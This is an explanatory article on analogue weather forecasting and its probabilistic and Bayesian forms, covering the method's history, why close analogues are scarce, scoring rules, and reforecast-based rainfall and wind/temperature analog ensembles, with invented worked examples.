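# Probabilistic and Bayesian analogue forecasting of weather and climate

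## What an analogue forecast is, and what makes a forecast probabilistic

An analogue forecast predicts the weather by finding past states that closely resemble the present one, called analogues ("analogs" in American usage), and using what followed them as a guide. It works from an archive of past states, called the library, and a record of what followed each, without equations of the atmosphere. Meteorologists use it to forecast rain, wind and temperature a few days ahead, to produce outlooks months ahead, and to turn the coarse output of global climate models into local values. The quantity being forecast, such as tomorrow's rain in one town, is called the predictand.

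For decades, analogue forecasting usually gave a single value, and it was more a craft than a branch of statistics. Bopp, Shaby and colleagues (2019), in *Projecting Flood-Inducing Precipitation with a Bayesian Analogue Model*, describe the older versions as empirical and somewhat ad hoc, and attempts at a probabilistic framework as recent. The Bayesian versions are recent, but meteorologists had been deriving probabilities from analogues for rather longer.

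### A small example

Suppose a forecaster wants tomorrow's rain in a town and describes today's weather by only two numbers, the air pressure at a station to the west and at another to the east. Today they read 1004 and 1012 hectopascals (hPa). The library holds six past days, with invented figures:

| Past day | West (hPa) | East (hPa) | Distance from today | Rain the day after (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
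| A | 1005 | 1012 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 1004 | 1010 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1004 | 1015 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1007 | 1016 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 1016 | 1017 | 13 | 0 |
| F | 1024 | 1027 | 25 | 0 |

Distance here is straight-line (Euclidean). Day D, for example, differs from today by 3 hPa in the west and 4 hPa in the east, so its distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 hPa. The simplest analogue forecast copies the outcome of the nearest day, so it predicts 8 mm. Day B was almost as close, but the day after it was dry, which is a reason to doubt that forecast. Averaging the outcomes of the four nearest days gives 3 mm. Weighting each outcome in proportion to exp(−distance / mean distance of the four), so that closer days count more, gives an average of 4.0 mm.

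The forecasts of 8, 3 and 4 mm came from the same library and the same present state, and differ only in how the forecaster used the neighbours. In every version of the method, the forecaster must choose the library, the distance measure, the number of neighbours and their weights.

A longer library contains closer matches. It can come from observations or from a numerical model run over many years, but it helps only as long as the climate that produced it still behaves like today's. Measuring the distance between two states means choosing which variables describe a state and how to compare them. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who discovered chaos in simple models of the atmosphere, set a strict standard for similarity. According to Gravelle, he wanted two states to count as similar only if they fell at the same time of year and agreed in the global three-dimensional fields of wind, pressure,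 temperature, water vapour and clouds, as well as in sea temperature and snow cover. Working systems use much looser criteria. *Continuous time analogues*, a running archive from the French climate laboratory LSCE, compares maps of sea-level pressure and tracks the 20 best analogues. It counts an analogue as good only if its map correlates above 0.65 with the target and its root-mean-square difference falls in the lowest 30%.

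Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, explain that using more analogues makes the estimate less sensitive to noise (lower variance) but brings in days that resemble the present less (higher bias), and that a few tens have become standard. A weighting rule, or kernel, then reduces a day's influence as its distance from the present state grows, and a parameter called the bandwidth sets how quickly. The number of analogues, the kernel and the bandwidth all affect the forecast, as McDermott, Wikle and Millspaugh (2017) point out in *A Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Analog Forecasting Model for Count Data*. Earlier users had mostly chosen them by rule of thumb, or by searching for the settings that best predicted withheld data.

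### Weather maps, Lorenz and delay vectors

Until the First World War, forecasters relied largely on their memory of similar past weather patterns, according to *The prediction of future from the past*. McDermott and Wikle (2015), in *A Model-Based Approach for Analog Spatio-Temporal Dynamic Forecasting*, trace the formal method to Weickmann, who matched weather maps by "points of symmetry" in 1924, and to Krick and Elliott, who championed the idea in 1941. Krick is said to have used analogues to forecast the D-Day weather, though parts of that story are controversial. Numerical weather prediction, which solves the equations of the atmosphere on a computer, then replaced map matching for forecasts of a few days, but analogues remained in use at longer ranges.

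In 1969 Lorenz used analogues to estimate how far ahead the weather could be forecast. If the atmosphere returned almost exactly to an earlier state, the speed at which the two histories then drifted apart would show how fast small errors grow. He took five years of twice-daily heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere, and compared states from different years that fell within a month of each other in the calendar. This gave more than 400,000 pairs, according to the thesis *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*. The closest pair still differed by more than half the average difference in the sample. The smallest differences grew by nearly 10% a day. Lorenz reported "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones", and he distrusted the growth rate because mediocre analogues probably drift apart more slowly than good ones would.

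The modern form of the method owes as much to ecology as to meteorology. In 1990 George Sugihara and Robert May forecast series of measles cases, chickenpox cases and marine plankton by following the past states most similar to the present one. Farmer and Sidorowich (1987), in *Predicting Chaotic Time Series*, had already used a similar method for laboratory fluids and a standard chaotic equation. In both cases the obstacle was that a single series of counts or readings describes very little of a system. For example, a barometer reading of 1004 hPa means something different when the pressure is falling than when it is rising.

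The remedy is an embedding, which describes the state by several successive values, [x(t), x(t−τ), …, x(t−(E−1)τ)], where τ is a fixed delay and E is the number of values. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that, under mild conditions, if a system's states lie on a smooth surface of d dimensions, then 2d + 1 successive values of almost any single measurement are enough to reconstruct that surface without mapping distinct states to the same point. For a two-dimensional system, five readings from one instrument would be enough. *Cardiotocography analysis by empirical dynamic modeling and Gaussian processes*, a paper on monitoring the fetal heart, gives the formal statement. McDermott and Wikle stress that embedding also helps forecasting, because the forecaster compares trajectories and can exclude a past day that briefly resembled the present but was developing differently.

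Sugihara and May's procedure, simplex projection, turns each date into such a vector, finds the E + 1 nearest vectors in the library, and takes a weighted average of what followed them. *Empirical dynamic modelling and enhanced causal analysis of short-length Culex abundance timeseries* lists the formula for the weights, the same exponential ones that gave 4.0 mm above. To choose E, the length of the vector, forecasters repeat the forecast for known dates with different values and keep the one that predicts best. The procedure also helps to tell chaos from measurement noise, because skill falls sharply as forecasts reach further ahead in a chaotic series but stays about level in a noisy one.

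### Why good analogues are scarce

In 1994, Huug van den Dool explained Lorenz's failure by relating the length of the library, the distance to the nearest analogue, and the number of independent ways in which the weather over a region can vary, called its degrees of freedom. He found that one would need a library on the order of 10³⁰ years long to find two weather maps that match within the observational error of the time over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere.

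Platzer and colleagues restate his reasoning. Let α be the probability that two randomly chosen states agree to within some tolerance in one degree of freedom. With N independent degrees of freedom all of them must agree at once, which has probability α^N. The chance that all L states in a library miss is (1 − α^N)^L, and for a 95% chance of at least one hit the library must satisfy

L > −ln(0.05) / α^N ≈ 3 / α^N.

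For α = 0.1 and three degrees of freedom, the library needs about 3,000 independent days, or eight years. With ten degrees of freedom, it needs 30 billion days, or about 80 million years. Real waits are longer because each day's weather resembles the previous day's, so a library holds fewer independent states than days. These are typical figures, but Nicolis showed in 1998 that some weather patterns need a much larger library than others.

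A small region helps because it has fewer degrees of freedom, and since N is an exponent, reducing it shortens the wait for a good match far more than lengthening the archive could. Describing the hemisphere by two or three leading patterns also reduces N. These are usually empirical orthogonal functions (EOFs), the few spatial patterns that account for most of the variation in a field. The match then covers only those patterns and may be poor in everything else. Van den Dool also proposed the constructed analogue, which gets around the scarcity of natural analogues by combining several past maps linearly into one that fits the present. In at least one test, specifying US surface weather from the pressure pattern aloft, it did clearly better than any natural analogue.

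*The prediction of future from the past* makes a good case that chaos limits analogue forecasting less than the number of degrees of freedom does. By Kac's lemma, the average time a system takes to return to a given neighbourhood is one over the probability of being there. That probability shrinks exponentially with the number of degrees of freedom, whether the motion is chaotic or regular. The tutorial gives the example of tides, which are chaotic but can be predicted well from past records because only a few degrees of freedom matter at the scales sailors care about. Mediocre analogues may likewise give useful forecasts of the weather's large, slow patterns.

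A short record gives little help in forecasting the El Niño cycle, the slow warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article from the US agency NOAA, reports that the six past cases chosen as closest to the current one later diverged widely, and argues that a better way of choosing cases would hardly reduce the spread.

### From one value to a distribution

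The wide spread that makes a single forecast unreliable is also useful information. A probabilistic forecast estimates the conditional distribution f(y | x), the probability of every possible value y of the predictand given the present state x. In the small example, the four weighted neighbours give a rough estimate: 29% for no rain, 10% for 1 mm, 20% for 3 mm and 41% for 8 mm, so the chance of rain is 71%. The average, 4.0 mm, is an amount that followed none of the four days, and it does not show that a dry day and a wet one were both likely.

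In a probabilistic forecast, the neighbours serve as an ensemble whose outcomes stand in for draws from f(y | x). With a long enough library and close enough matches, the counted frequencies approach the true conditional probabilities. Four outcomes are too few, since they put the chance of 10 mm at exactly zero, so the method needs dozens, or else a smooth curve fitted through a handful. But the additional neighbours are further from the target. By Platzer and colleagues' formula, the 30th-best analogue is on average about six times as far from the target as the best one in two dimensions, but only about a fifth further in twenty, where even the best is distant. They also calculate that, to keep the K-th analogue as close as the best one was, the number of dimensions used to describe the weather must be multiplied by 1 − log K / log L. With a library of L = 10,000 independent days and K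 = 30 analogues, a forecaster who could use ten dimensions for a single match can use about six.

The spread among analogues mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from information missing from x. Two pressure readings don't include humidity, so the variation in rain due to humidity belongs in f(y | x). The second comes from imperfect matches. Day D is in the ensemble despite being 5 hPa away, and any difference this makes to the rain is an error in the estimate of f. Platzer and Chapron (2025) list this error among the sources of uncertainty in analogue forecasts, because the distances are never zero and the initial mismatch grows in a chaotic system.

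An analogue forecast can be probabilistic without Bayesian statistics. Van den Dool (1989) observed that there are usually several good analogues for a forecast at a single location, that probabilistic forecasts "naturally suggest themselves", and that the spread among the analogues was an excellent predictor of forecast accuracy. Fraedrich (2007) likewise treats nearest neighbours in delay coordinates as an ensemble whose spread over time measures predictability. Both approaches yield probabilities without using a prior.

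### What Bayes' theorem adds

A method is Bayesian when it puts probabilities on its own unknown settings as well as on the weather. Let θ stand for such a setting, for instance the bandwidth, and D for the past data. The forecaster starts from a prior p(θ), which says how plausible each value is before seeing the data. The likelihood p(D | θ) says how probable the data are if θ has that value. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

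p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D),

where p(D) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The forecast then averages over every value of θ in proportion to its posterior probability:

f(y | x, D) = ∫ f(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

This is the posterior predictive distribution. In the rain example, suppose the weights are exp(−distance / b) and the bandwidth b is either 1 hPa or 10 hPa. With b = 1 hPa, day A gets most of the weight and the chance of more than 5 mm is 66%. With b = 10 hPa, the four days count almost equally and the chance is 29%. If the two values are equally plausible beforehand and the past data are three times as probable under b = 10 hPa, the posterior probabilities are 75% for 10 hPa and 25% for 1 hPa. The predictive chance of heavy rain is then 0.75 × 29% + 0.25 × 66%, or about 39%. A forecaster who picked the more probable bandwidth would have forecast 29% and ignored the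 uncertainty about b. McDermott and Wikle criticise most earlier analogue methods for the same fault, and they put priors on such choices instead. With many unknowns the integral has no closed-form solution, so forecasters approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a simulation method that draws samples from the posterior.

A prior does not make the resulting probabilities right. Bayesian or not, a forecast distribution has to face what actually happened.

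### Scoring a distribution

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A forecast that always gave the climatology, the long-run frequency for the place and season, would be well calibrated but nearly useless. Forecasts should therefore also be sharp, meaning that their distributions are narrow, and the usual aim is the sharpest forecast that stays calibrated.

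The rank histogram checks the calibration of an ensemble. Sorting an ensemble of, say, 20 members divides the possible values into 21 intervals, and the histogram counts how often the observation falls in each one. Over many days, a reliable ensemble gives roughly equal counts. A U shape means that the observation falls outside the ensemble too often, so the spread is too small. A hump in the middle indicates too much spread, and a slope indicates bias. A flat histogram is necessary for calibration but does not guarantee it, because opposite errors on different kinds of day can cancel.

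For an event such as "some rain", the Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier skill score compares it with a baseline, here climatology:

BSS = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of climatology).

A perfect forecast scores 1, one no better than climatology scores 0, and a worse one goes negative.

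The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole forecast distribution. It adds up, over all thresholds, the squared difference between the forecast probability of staying at or below the threshold and the outcome, which is 1 if the observation was at or below the threshold and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the predictand. For an ensemble with equal weights, it equals the average distance from the members to the observation minus half the average distance between members, taken over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. For a single-valued forecast it equals the absolute error, so the score can compare single-valued and probabilistic forecasts directly. If 2 mm fell in the example, copying day A would score 6 mm, forecasting the plain average 1 mm, and using the four days as an equally weighted ensemble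 about 0.9 mm. The distance-weighted ensemble would score about 1.5 mm, worse than the plain average, because it gave day A more weight. One day is not enough to judge the weights, so forecasters average the score over hundreds or thousands of days.

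## Rainfall probabilities from past forecasts of the same model

Analogue forecasters usually match today's weather with past weather, but Hamill and Whitaker (2006), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based on Reforecast Analogs*, matched a numerical model's current rain forecast with the same model's past forecasts. They found past dates for which the model had forecast nearly the same rain and counted how often a given amount fell on those dates.

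Suppose the model predicts 6 mm of rain for a town tomorrow, and the archive holds 50 dates with a forecast close to 6 mm. If more than 2.5 mm fell on 15 of those dates, the probability of more than 2.5 mm tomorrow is 15/50, or 30%. The 6 mm forecast serves only to pick the dates. Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen (2006), in *Reforecasts*, the overview article that introduced the method, explain why it helps to compare the forecast with past forecasts rather than past observations. If a model usually predicts too much rain, days whose observed rain resembles its forecast will be too wet as well, whereas days with a similar forecast will have the drier outcomes that usually follow it.

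The method only works if the old forecasts come from the same version of the model as today's, because a different version makes different errors. Weather centres keep upgrading their models, so the group kept one version fixed and ran it for every day since 1979. They called the results reforecasts.

### What an unlimited archive would give

Hamill and Whitaker write the goal as f(xᵗ | xᶠ), the distribution of the true state xᵗ given today's forecast xᶠ. This is the conditional distribution f(y | x) again, with a model's forecast in the place of the present weather. Imagine a stable climate and an almost endless archive, in which s past forecasts are practically identical to today's. The probability that the rain exceeds a threshold T is then

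P(xᵗ > T) ≈ (number of those s dates on which the observed rain exceeded T) / s.

As s grows, this fraction converges on the correct probability however flawed the model is, because the observed outcomes already reflect the errors in such forecasts. Counting the members of today's ensemble gives the correct probability only if the model is perfect and its members represent the uncertainty properly. The observations can also be much more detailed than the forecast, and counting them then turns a coarse forecast into a local one.

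An idealised case shows how the forecast probabilities depend on the model's quality. Suppose forecast and observation are jointly normal with correlation r, each measured in standard deviations from its own average. Given a forecast x, the observation is then normal with mean r·x and variance 1 − r². If r = 0, this is the climatology, whatever the model predicted. If r is close to 1, the distribution is so narrow around x that the forecast is nearly a perfect single-valued one. If r = 0.6, a forecast two standard deviations above average gives an expected observation 1.2 standard deviations above average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Hamill and Whitaker conclude that the method should improve whenever the model does, and should never score worse than climatology except through sampling error.

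### Four simplifications

No such archive exists. Van den Dool's calculation showed that near-identical global states are too rare, and over billions of years the continents would also move. Hamill and Whitaker therefore suggest four ways to relax the requirements.

The forecaster can limit the matching to the region around the place of interest. For rain in Washington, D.C., it doesn't matter whether two forecasts agree about distant places.

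The forecaster can also match only the average of the ensemble, which discards its spread. When Hamill and Whitaker instead looked for analogues of each member separately, the forecasts were about as good at short range and clearly worse at longer range in the cool season. They suggest that averaging filters out unpredictable detail, and that a search on single members mostly matches this noise.

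A third saving is to match few variables, in this case only the forecast rain. Adding temperature and wind with equal weight lowered the skill, because a date could then be selected for its temperature even if its rain forecast matched poorly. Adding precipitable water (the total water vapour in the column of air) with a weight of 30% improved forecasts of light rain in the warm season. However, a user who wants the chance of a day that is cold, windy and wet needs analogues that match in all three variables.

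Finally, the archive can cover decades instead of a much longer period, so that the climate is roughly stable throughout. This is the most harmful compromise, because 25 years of data include few cases of heavy rain at any one place.

### The procedure and the test

The model was the 1998 version of the US Global Forecast System, with a grid spacing of about 200 km, already coarse by the standards of 2006. It produced 15 forecasts a day from slightly different starting states. Hamill and Whitaker used the years 1979 to 2003 and forecasts of 24-hour rain up to six days ahead, for the whole of the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii. For the observed rain they used an analysis on a 32-km grid. Their basic analogue method has four steps:

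1. Take the ensemble-mean rain forecast at 16 coarse grid points, a square of four by four with about 256 km between neighbours.
2. Compare it with the forecasts for the same lead time in the 24 other years, within a 91-day window centred on the date, because the model's errors change with the season. This leaves 24 × 91 = 2,184 candidates.
3. Keep the n dates with the smallest root-mean-square difference over the 16 points.
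4. Look up the observed rain on those dates in the middle of the square and count how often it passed the threshold.

Shifting the square and repeating the search gives a national map. The reported results use the best of n = 10, 25, 50 and 75. The best n was smaller for heavy rain and short lead times. The method puts no prior on n, so it is probabilistic but not Bayesian.

For a West Coast storm in late December 1996, the raw ensemble predicted record rain both near Mount Shasta in California and at Medford in Oregon, and the archive held no forecast as wet for either place. On the dates with the most similar forecasts, the observed rain near Mount Shasta was often heavier than the model had forecast, so counting those observations raised the forecast there. At Medford, which lies in the lee of mountains that the model's smoothed terrain did not resolve, the observed rain was usually lighter,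 so the counting lowered the forecast.

Hamill and Whitaker compared ten techniques: counting the raw ensemble members, counting bias-corrected members, the basic analogue method, six variants of it, and logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to all the past cases. The table gives Brier skill scores for five of them, where 0 means no better than climatology.

| Technique | 2.5 mm, day 1 | 2.5 mm, day 3 | 2.5 mm, day 6 | 25 mm, day 1 | 25 mm, day 3 | 25 mm, day 6 |
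|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble counts | 0.084 | −0.110 | −0.255 | 0.053 | −0.062 | −0.056 |
| Bias-corrected counts | 0.264 | 0.060 | −0.203 | 0.011 | −0.068 | −0.089 |
| Basic analogue | 0.403 | 0.265 | 0.085 | 0.182 | 0.089 | 0.020 |
| Logistic regression | 0.411 | 0.256 | 0.082 | 0.190 | 0.083 | 0.022 |
| Smoothed rank analogue | 0.426 | 0.278 | 0.093 | 0.183 | 0.091 | 0.022 |

The basic analogue method scored much better than the raw ensemble. From the second day on, the raw counts were worse than climatology at both thresholds, while the analogue method stayed better than climatology throughout. At 2.5 mm, the analogue forecast for six days ahead scored as well as the raw ensemble's forecast for the next day.

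Part of this gain comes from the weak baseline, an old model with a coarse grid and no local detail. But Hamill and colleagues also compared the analogue forecasts for January to March of 2002 and 2003 with those of the operational US ensemble, which had twice the old model's resolution for the first three and a half days. The analogue forecasts were still much better, mainly because their probabilities separated wet situations from dry ones more clearly.

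The absolute scores overstate the skill, as Hamill and Whitaker warn in an appendix. They added up the Brier scores over all grid points before dividing by the climatological score, so places where rain is common dominate. A place where the event happens on 20% of days contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the climatological score, while a desert where it happens on 1% of days contributes only about 0.01. For one-day forecasts of 25 mm in winter, the national figure was about 0.27, but far less than half the map reached it.

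### Why correcting the bias was not enough

The bias correction in the table is quantile mapping. If a forecast of 7 mm is at the 91st percentile of the model's own forecasts, the forecaster replaces it with the 91st percentile of the observations, perhaps 5.6 mm. The corrected forecasts have the right long-run distribution, but the correction lowered the skill for 25 mm at most lead times and made summer forecasts worse.

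In the idealised case above, quantile mapping changes nothing, because forecast and observation already have the same distribution. A forecast of 2 stays at 2, although the expected outcome is 1.2. Hamill and Whitaker found the same fault in August forecasts for northern Mississippi. The model produced heavy rain too rarely, so the mapping raised a forecast of 30 mm to about 45 mm. But the model was also poor at predicting which days would have heavy rain, and after forecasts above about 17 mm, less rain fell on average than predicted, so the mapping moved the forecast the wrong way. Quantile mapping also does nothing about an ensemble whose spread is too small, whereas the analogues correct both the centre and the spread.

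The basic analogue method gave probabilities that were too low at short range, because light rain is more common than heavy rain and the nearest matches to a given forecast therefore tend to be slightly drier than it. Matching the rank of each amount among the past forecasts, instead of the amount itself, balanced wetter and drier matches. This raised the score for 2.5 mm on day 1 from 0.403 to 0.420 but slightly lowered the scores for 25 mm. Matching over a small region worked better at short range and over a large one at longer range, because the observed rain that best correlated with a forecast lay on average about 155 km from the forecast point one day ahead and about 275 km away five days ahead.

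### Counting against a fitted curve

The comparison with logistic regression is less favourable to analogues than the comparison with the raw ensemble. Logistic regression estimates the probability as

P(xᵗ > T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂))),

where x₁ is the square root of the ensemble-mean rain, x₂ is the precipitable water, and the data determine the three coefficients at each grid point. The result is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the forecast gets wetter. In Hamill and Whitaker's test it slightly beat the basic analogue method on the first day and slightly trailed it on most later days. Even the best analogue variant led it by only about 0.01 to 0.02 at 2.5 mm, and on day 1 at 25 mm the regression had the highest score of all ten techniques. The analogue variant also had the benefit of spatial smoothing and the regression did not, so even that small lead may owe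 little to the counting.

Sampling error explains much of this. Return to the 15 wet days among 50 analogues. If the 50 outcomes are independent draws, the estimated probability of 0.30 has a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.065,

so the true probability could easily be anywhere from 17% to 43%. With ten analogues the standard error would be 0.145. The error is worse, relative to the probability, for rare events. If the true chance of 25 mm is 2%, a sample of 50 contains no such day more than a third of the time, and the forecast is then exactly zero.

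A curve with three coefficients is fitted to all 2,184 days. If the days were independent, its standard error at a typical point would be about √(0.21 × 3 / 2184) ≈ 0.017, the same as from counting over about 730 good analogues. The actual standard error is larger because successive days resemble one another, but the curve still has a considerable advantage. Counting over n independent analogues lowers the skill by (1 − S)/n on average, where S is the skill that the exact probabilities would have. For S = 0.4 and n = 50 the loss is 0.012, about the size of the gaps between the better techniques in the table.

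The logistic curve is stable because it assumes a shape, and for rain that assumption is fairly safe. In the idealised case, the true probability of exceeding a threshold rises with the forecast in an S-shape that a logistic curve fits closely. Counting analogues would clearly do better only if the relation had kinks or reversals that a smooth curve cannot follow, and the archive were large enough to show them. Hamill and Whitaker found different errors at 25 mm, where the regression gave high probabilities too often and the analogues too rarely, but these errors reduced skill by similar amounts overall.

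Logistic regression and analogue forecasting differ most in extreme cases. Hamill's lecture slides *Ensemble Weather Forecasting and PQPF* compare them on the American "Storm of the Century" of March 1993. Logistic regression extrapolated beyond the data and gave much higher probabilities of heavy rain than the analogues, nearly all of which came from days with lighter forecasts. The higher probabilities suited that storm, but they depended on the shape of the fitted curve in a range with hardly any data to check it. Analogue forecasts have the advantage of using only amounts that have been observed, but they therefore cannot predict a record.

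Counting has practical advantages that the skill scores do not measure. Once the forecaster has the dates, the same 50 outcomes give the probability for any threshold, whereas the regression needs a new fit for each one. Counting also took less computation.

### What later reforecasts changed

In *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part II*, Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008) tested whether a better model would still need correcting. They used the 2005 model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which was much better than the 1998 American model, and a stricter skill score that compares only places with similar climates. By this score, the raw forecasts of both models had little or negative skill, and the corrected forecasts of the old American model beat the raw forecasts of the new European one. Correcting the European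 model gained about two days of lead time for forecasts of 1 mm of rain in 12 hours. They corrected the forecasts with logistic regression, partly because they expected it to cope better than analogues with an archive of one forecast a week.

Raw forecasts have improved a good deal since then. *CSU-PCAST* (2025), a deep-learning ensemble from Colorado State University, outperforms both the European and the American ensembles on a 0.25° grid. Building a reforecast archive for such a system raises a new difficulty, because a network trained on the past few decades may make smaller errors on those dates than on future ones. The analogues would then be overconfident unless the forecaster kept some years out of the training.

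Rarer events need a longer archive. In the original American data, going from 3 to 24 years of reforecasts added little skill for 2.5 mm but a notable amount for 25 mm. In the 2008 comparison, the most recent 30 days were nearly enough for light rain, but at 10 mm a two-day forecast corrected with 20 years of weekly reforecasts was as good as a half-day forecast corrected with those 30 days. Daily reforecasts were only slightly better than weekly ones.

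*Analog Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Using GEFS Reforecasts and Climatology-Calibrated Precipitation Analyses* (2015) describes a revision of Hamill and Whitaker's method that reduces sampling error by adding data from 19 other places with similar rainfall and terrain, which gives it many more candidate analogues. It uses 50 analogues at short range and 200 at long range. With 200, the standard error of a 30% forecast is about 3 percentage points. The revised method also matches forecasts at a single grid point instead of over a region, and it smooths the resulting map. Its forecasts were much more skilful and reliable than the raw ensemble's, but not nearly as sharp.

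In the same year, a fitted distribution outperformed this improved version. *Statistical Postprocessing of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts by Fitting Censored, Shifted Gamma Distributions* (Scheuerer and Hamill, 2015) models the rain with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive amounts, shifted left so that part of it falls below zero. That part becomes the probability of no rain. Eight coefficients link the curve to the ensemble's mean, spread and other predictors. A single fit covers every threshold, unlike in logistic regression.

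Scheuerer and Hamill's fitted model beat the revised analogue method at thresholds of 1, 10 and 25 mm in 12 hours when tested on 12 years of newer reforecasts. It did better mainly because it gave high probabilities of heavy rain more often without losing reliability. An analogue forecast for a very wet day doesn't use what happened on moderately wet days, whereas the fitted model extends the relation it found on those days to wetter ones. Scheuerer and Hamill also pooled about 220,000 forecasts and observations per season from around Atlanta, and the distributions counted directly from these data were still noisy for the wettest forecasts. Their fitted model also needed a long archive.

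When NOAA upgraded its global ensemble in 2020, it also produced 20 years of reforecasts. Hamill, Stovern and Smith (2023), in *Improving National Blend of Models Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Using Long Time Series*, propose using them for the national guidance that US forecasters work from. They chose quantile mapping over analogues to stay close to the existing software, and added steps that weight the ensemble members and widen their spread. The old guidance was trained on only the previous 60 days, which caused problems when the seasons changed. At Ithaca, New York, a 10-mm forecast should be corrected to about 5 mm in August but about 8 mm in October. Hamill and colleagues acknowledge that fitted distributions or machine learning might be more skilful, particularly for heavy rain.

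Taiwan's weather service adopted analogues in 2021 for week-1 and week-2 rainfall forecasts and still uses them daily. *Statistical Postprocessing of Week-1 and Week-2 Precipitation Forecasts over Taiwan* (Chang, Toth and colleagues, 2024) adapted the 2006 method to weekly totals on a 1-km grid. Adding the ensemble's spread to the distance measure helped marginally. In the raw ensemble, the observed rain was lower than every member's forecast in 33% to 49% of cases. The analogue ensemble removed most of that bias and had a nearly flat rank histogram.

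Seven years of archived forecasts worked almost as well as 14, but three years were too few. The chosen setup used 20 analogues from an archive of about 1,100 weekly forecasts, so a 30% chance of heavy rain has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, even if every match is perfect.

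## The analog ensemble for wind and temperature

Hamill and Whitaker's method depended on 25 years of reforecasts from an unchanged model. Few weather services have such an archive, and many have only a year or so of forecasts from their current model. Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, showed that such a short archive can be enough for wind and temperature at a single station. Their method, the analog ensemble, turns a deterministic forecast (one run of a model, giving one value for each quantity) into a probability distribution.

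The analog ensemble also estimates the distribution of the observation given the model's forecast, but it searches for matches over a smaller area. Hamill and Whitaker compared rain forecasts over a square of 16 grid points, while the analog ensemble compares several variables at only one place and over a few hours. Hu, Cervone and colleagues (2023) point out in *Machine Learning Weather Analogs for Near-Surface Variables* that this drastically reduces the degrees of freedom and makes good matches easier to find.

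### The three steps

The forecaster repeats the procedure for each station and each lead time:

1. Compare the current forecast with every past forecast that the same model made for that place and lead time, and keep the closest ones.
2. Look up what the station observed at the times for which those past forecasts were valid.
3. Use these observations as the ensemble members.

The method therefore searches only among forecasts and builds the ensemble only from observations. As with rain, this corrects the model's bias without a separate step. The ensemble's spread also varies with the weather situation. Suppose the model predicts 9 m/s and the search finds the 21 closest past forecasts. If the 21 observed winds ranged from 3 to 12 m/s, the model has been unreliable in such weather and the forecast distribution is wide. If they ranged from 6 to 8 m/s, it is narrow. A single model run is thus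 enough to estimate the forecast's uncertainty, because the archive shows how far off similar runs were.

### The distance formula

Delle Monache and colleagues measure the distance between the current forecast F, valid at time t, and a past forecast A, valid at time t′, as

‖F_t, A_t′‖ = Σᵢ (wᵢ / σᵢ) · √( Σⱼ (F_{i,t+j} − A_{i,t′+j})² ).

The outer sum runs over the variables i, such as wind speed and temperature, and the inner sum over the times j from −t̃ to t̃. The window usually extends one step either side, so the formula compares three successive values. The weight wᵢ sets how much a variable counts. The standard deviation σᵢ is computed from past forecasts of that variable at the same place and lead time.

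Two invented past dates show what the window and the standard deviation do:

| | Forecast wind at 11:00, 12:00, 13:00 (m/s) | Forecast temperature at the same times (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 6, 8, 10 | 12, 13, 14 |
| Date P | 10, 8, 6 | 12, 13, 14 |
| Date Q | 7, 9, 10 | 15, 16, 17 |

At noon, date P matches today's forecast exactly in both variables, but the wind was dropping on that date and is rising today, perhaps because a front is approaching. Over the three hours, the wind term is √(4² + 0² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 for P and only √(1² + 1² + 0²) ≈ 1.4 for Q. Like an embedding, the window compares short trajectories instead of single moments.

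Date Q was 3 °C warmer throughout, which adds a temperature term of √27 ≈ 5.2. Adding the raw wind and temperature terms gives 5.7 for P and 6.6 for Q, so P would still be the better match. But a difference of 3 m/s in wind is far more unusual than one of 3 °C in temperature. If the past wind forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 m/s and the temperature forecasts one of 8 °C, dividing each term by its standard deviation before adding gives 2.8 for P and about 1.4 for Q, so Q is clearly closer. The division also removes the units, so the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit doesn't change the analogues.

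### The test at 550 American stations

Delle Monache and colleagues forecast the wind 10 m above the ground and the temperature at 2 m, up to 48 hours ahead. They compared the forecasts with observations from 550 stations across the contiguous United States from 23 April to 31 July 2011. The deterministic forecasts came from Environment Canada's Global Environmental Multiscale model, and the training archive covered only 12 to 15 months. They used 21 analogues and set every weight to one.

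Delle Monache and colleagues mainly compared the analog ensemble with Environment Canada's regional ensemble, which runs a numerical model 21 times. They used the regional ensemble both raw and calibrated by logistic regression. They also applied logistic regression to the same deterministic forecast that the analog ensemble used, to test whether analog matching makes better use of that forecast than a fitted curve does.

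The rank histograms of the analog ensemble were close to flat, and its probabilities were reliable.

Delle Monache and colleagues used the relative operating characteristic (ROC) to test whether the forecasts separated events from non-events. Suppose a user acts whenever the forecast probability reaches 30%. The hit rate is the share of events for which the user acted, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for non-events. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. Halving every probability would make reliable forecasts unreliable but leave the curve unchanged, so the ROC complements the reliability test.

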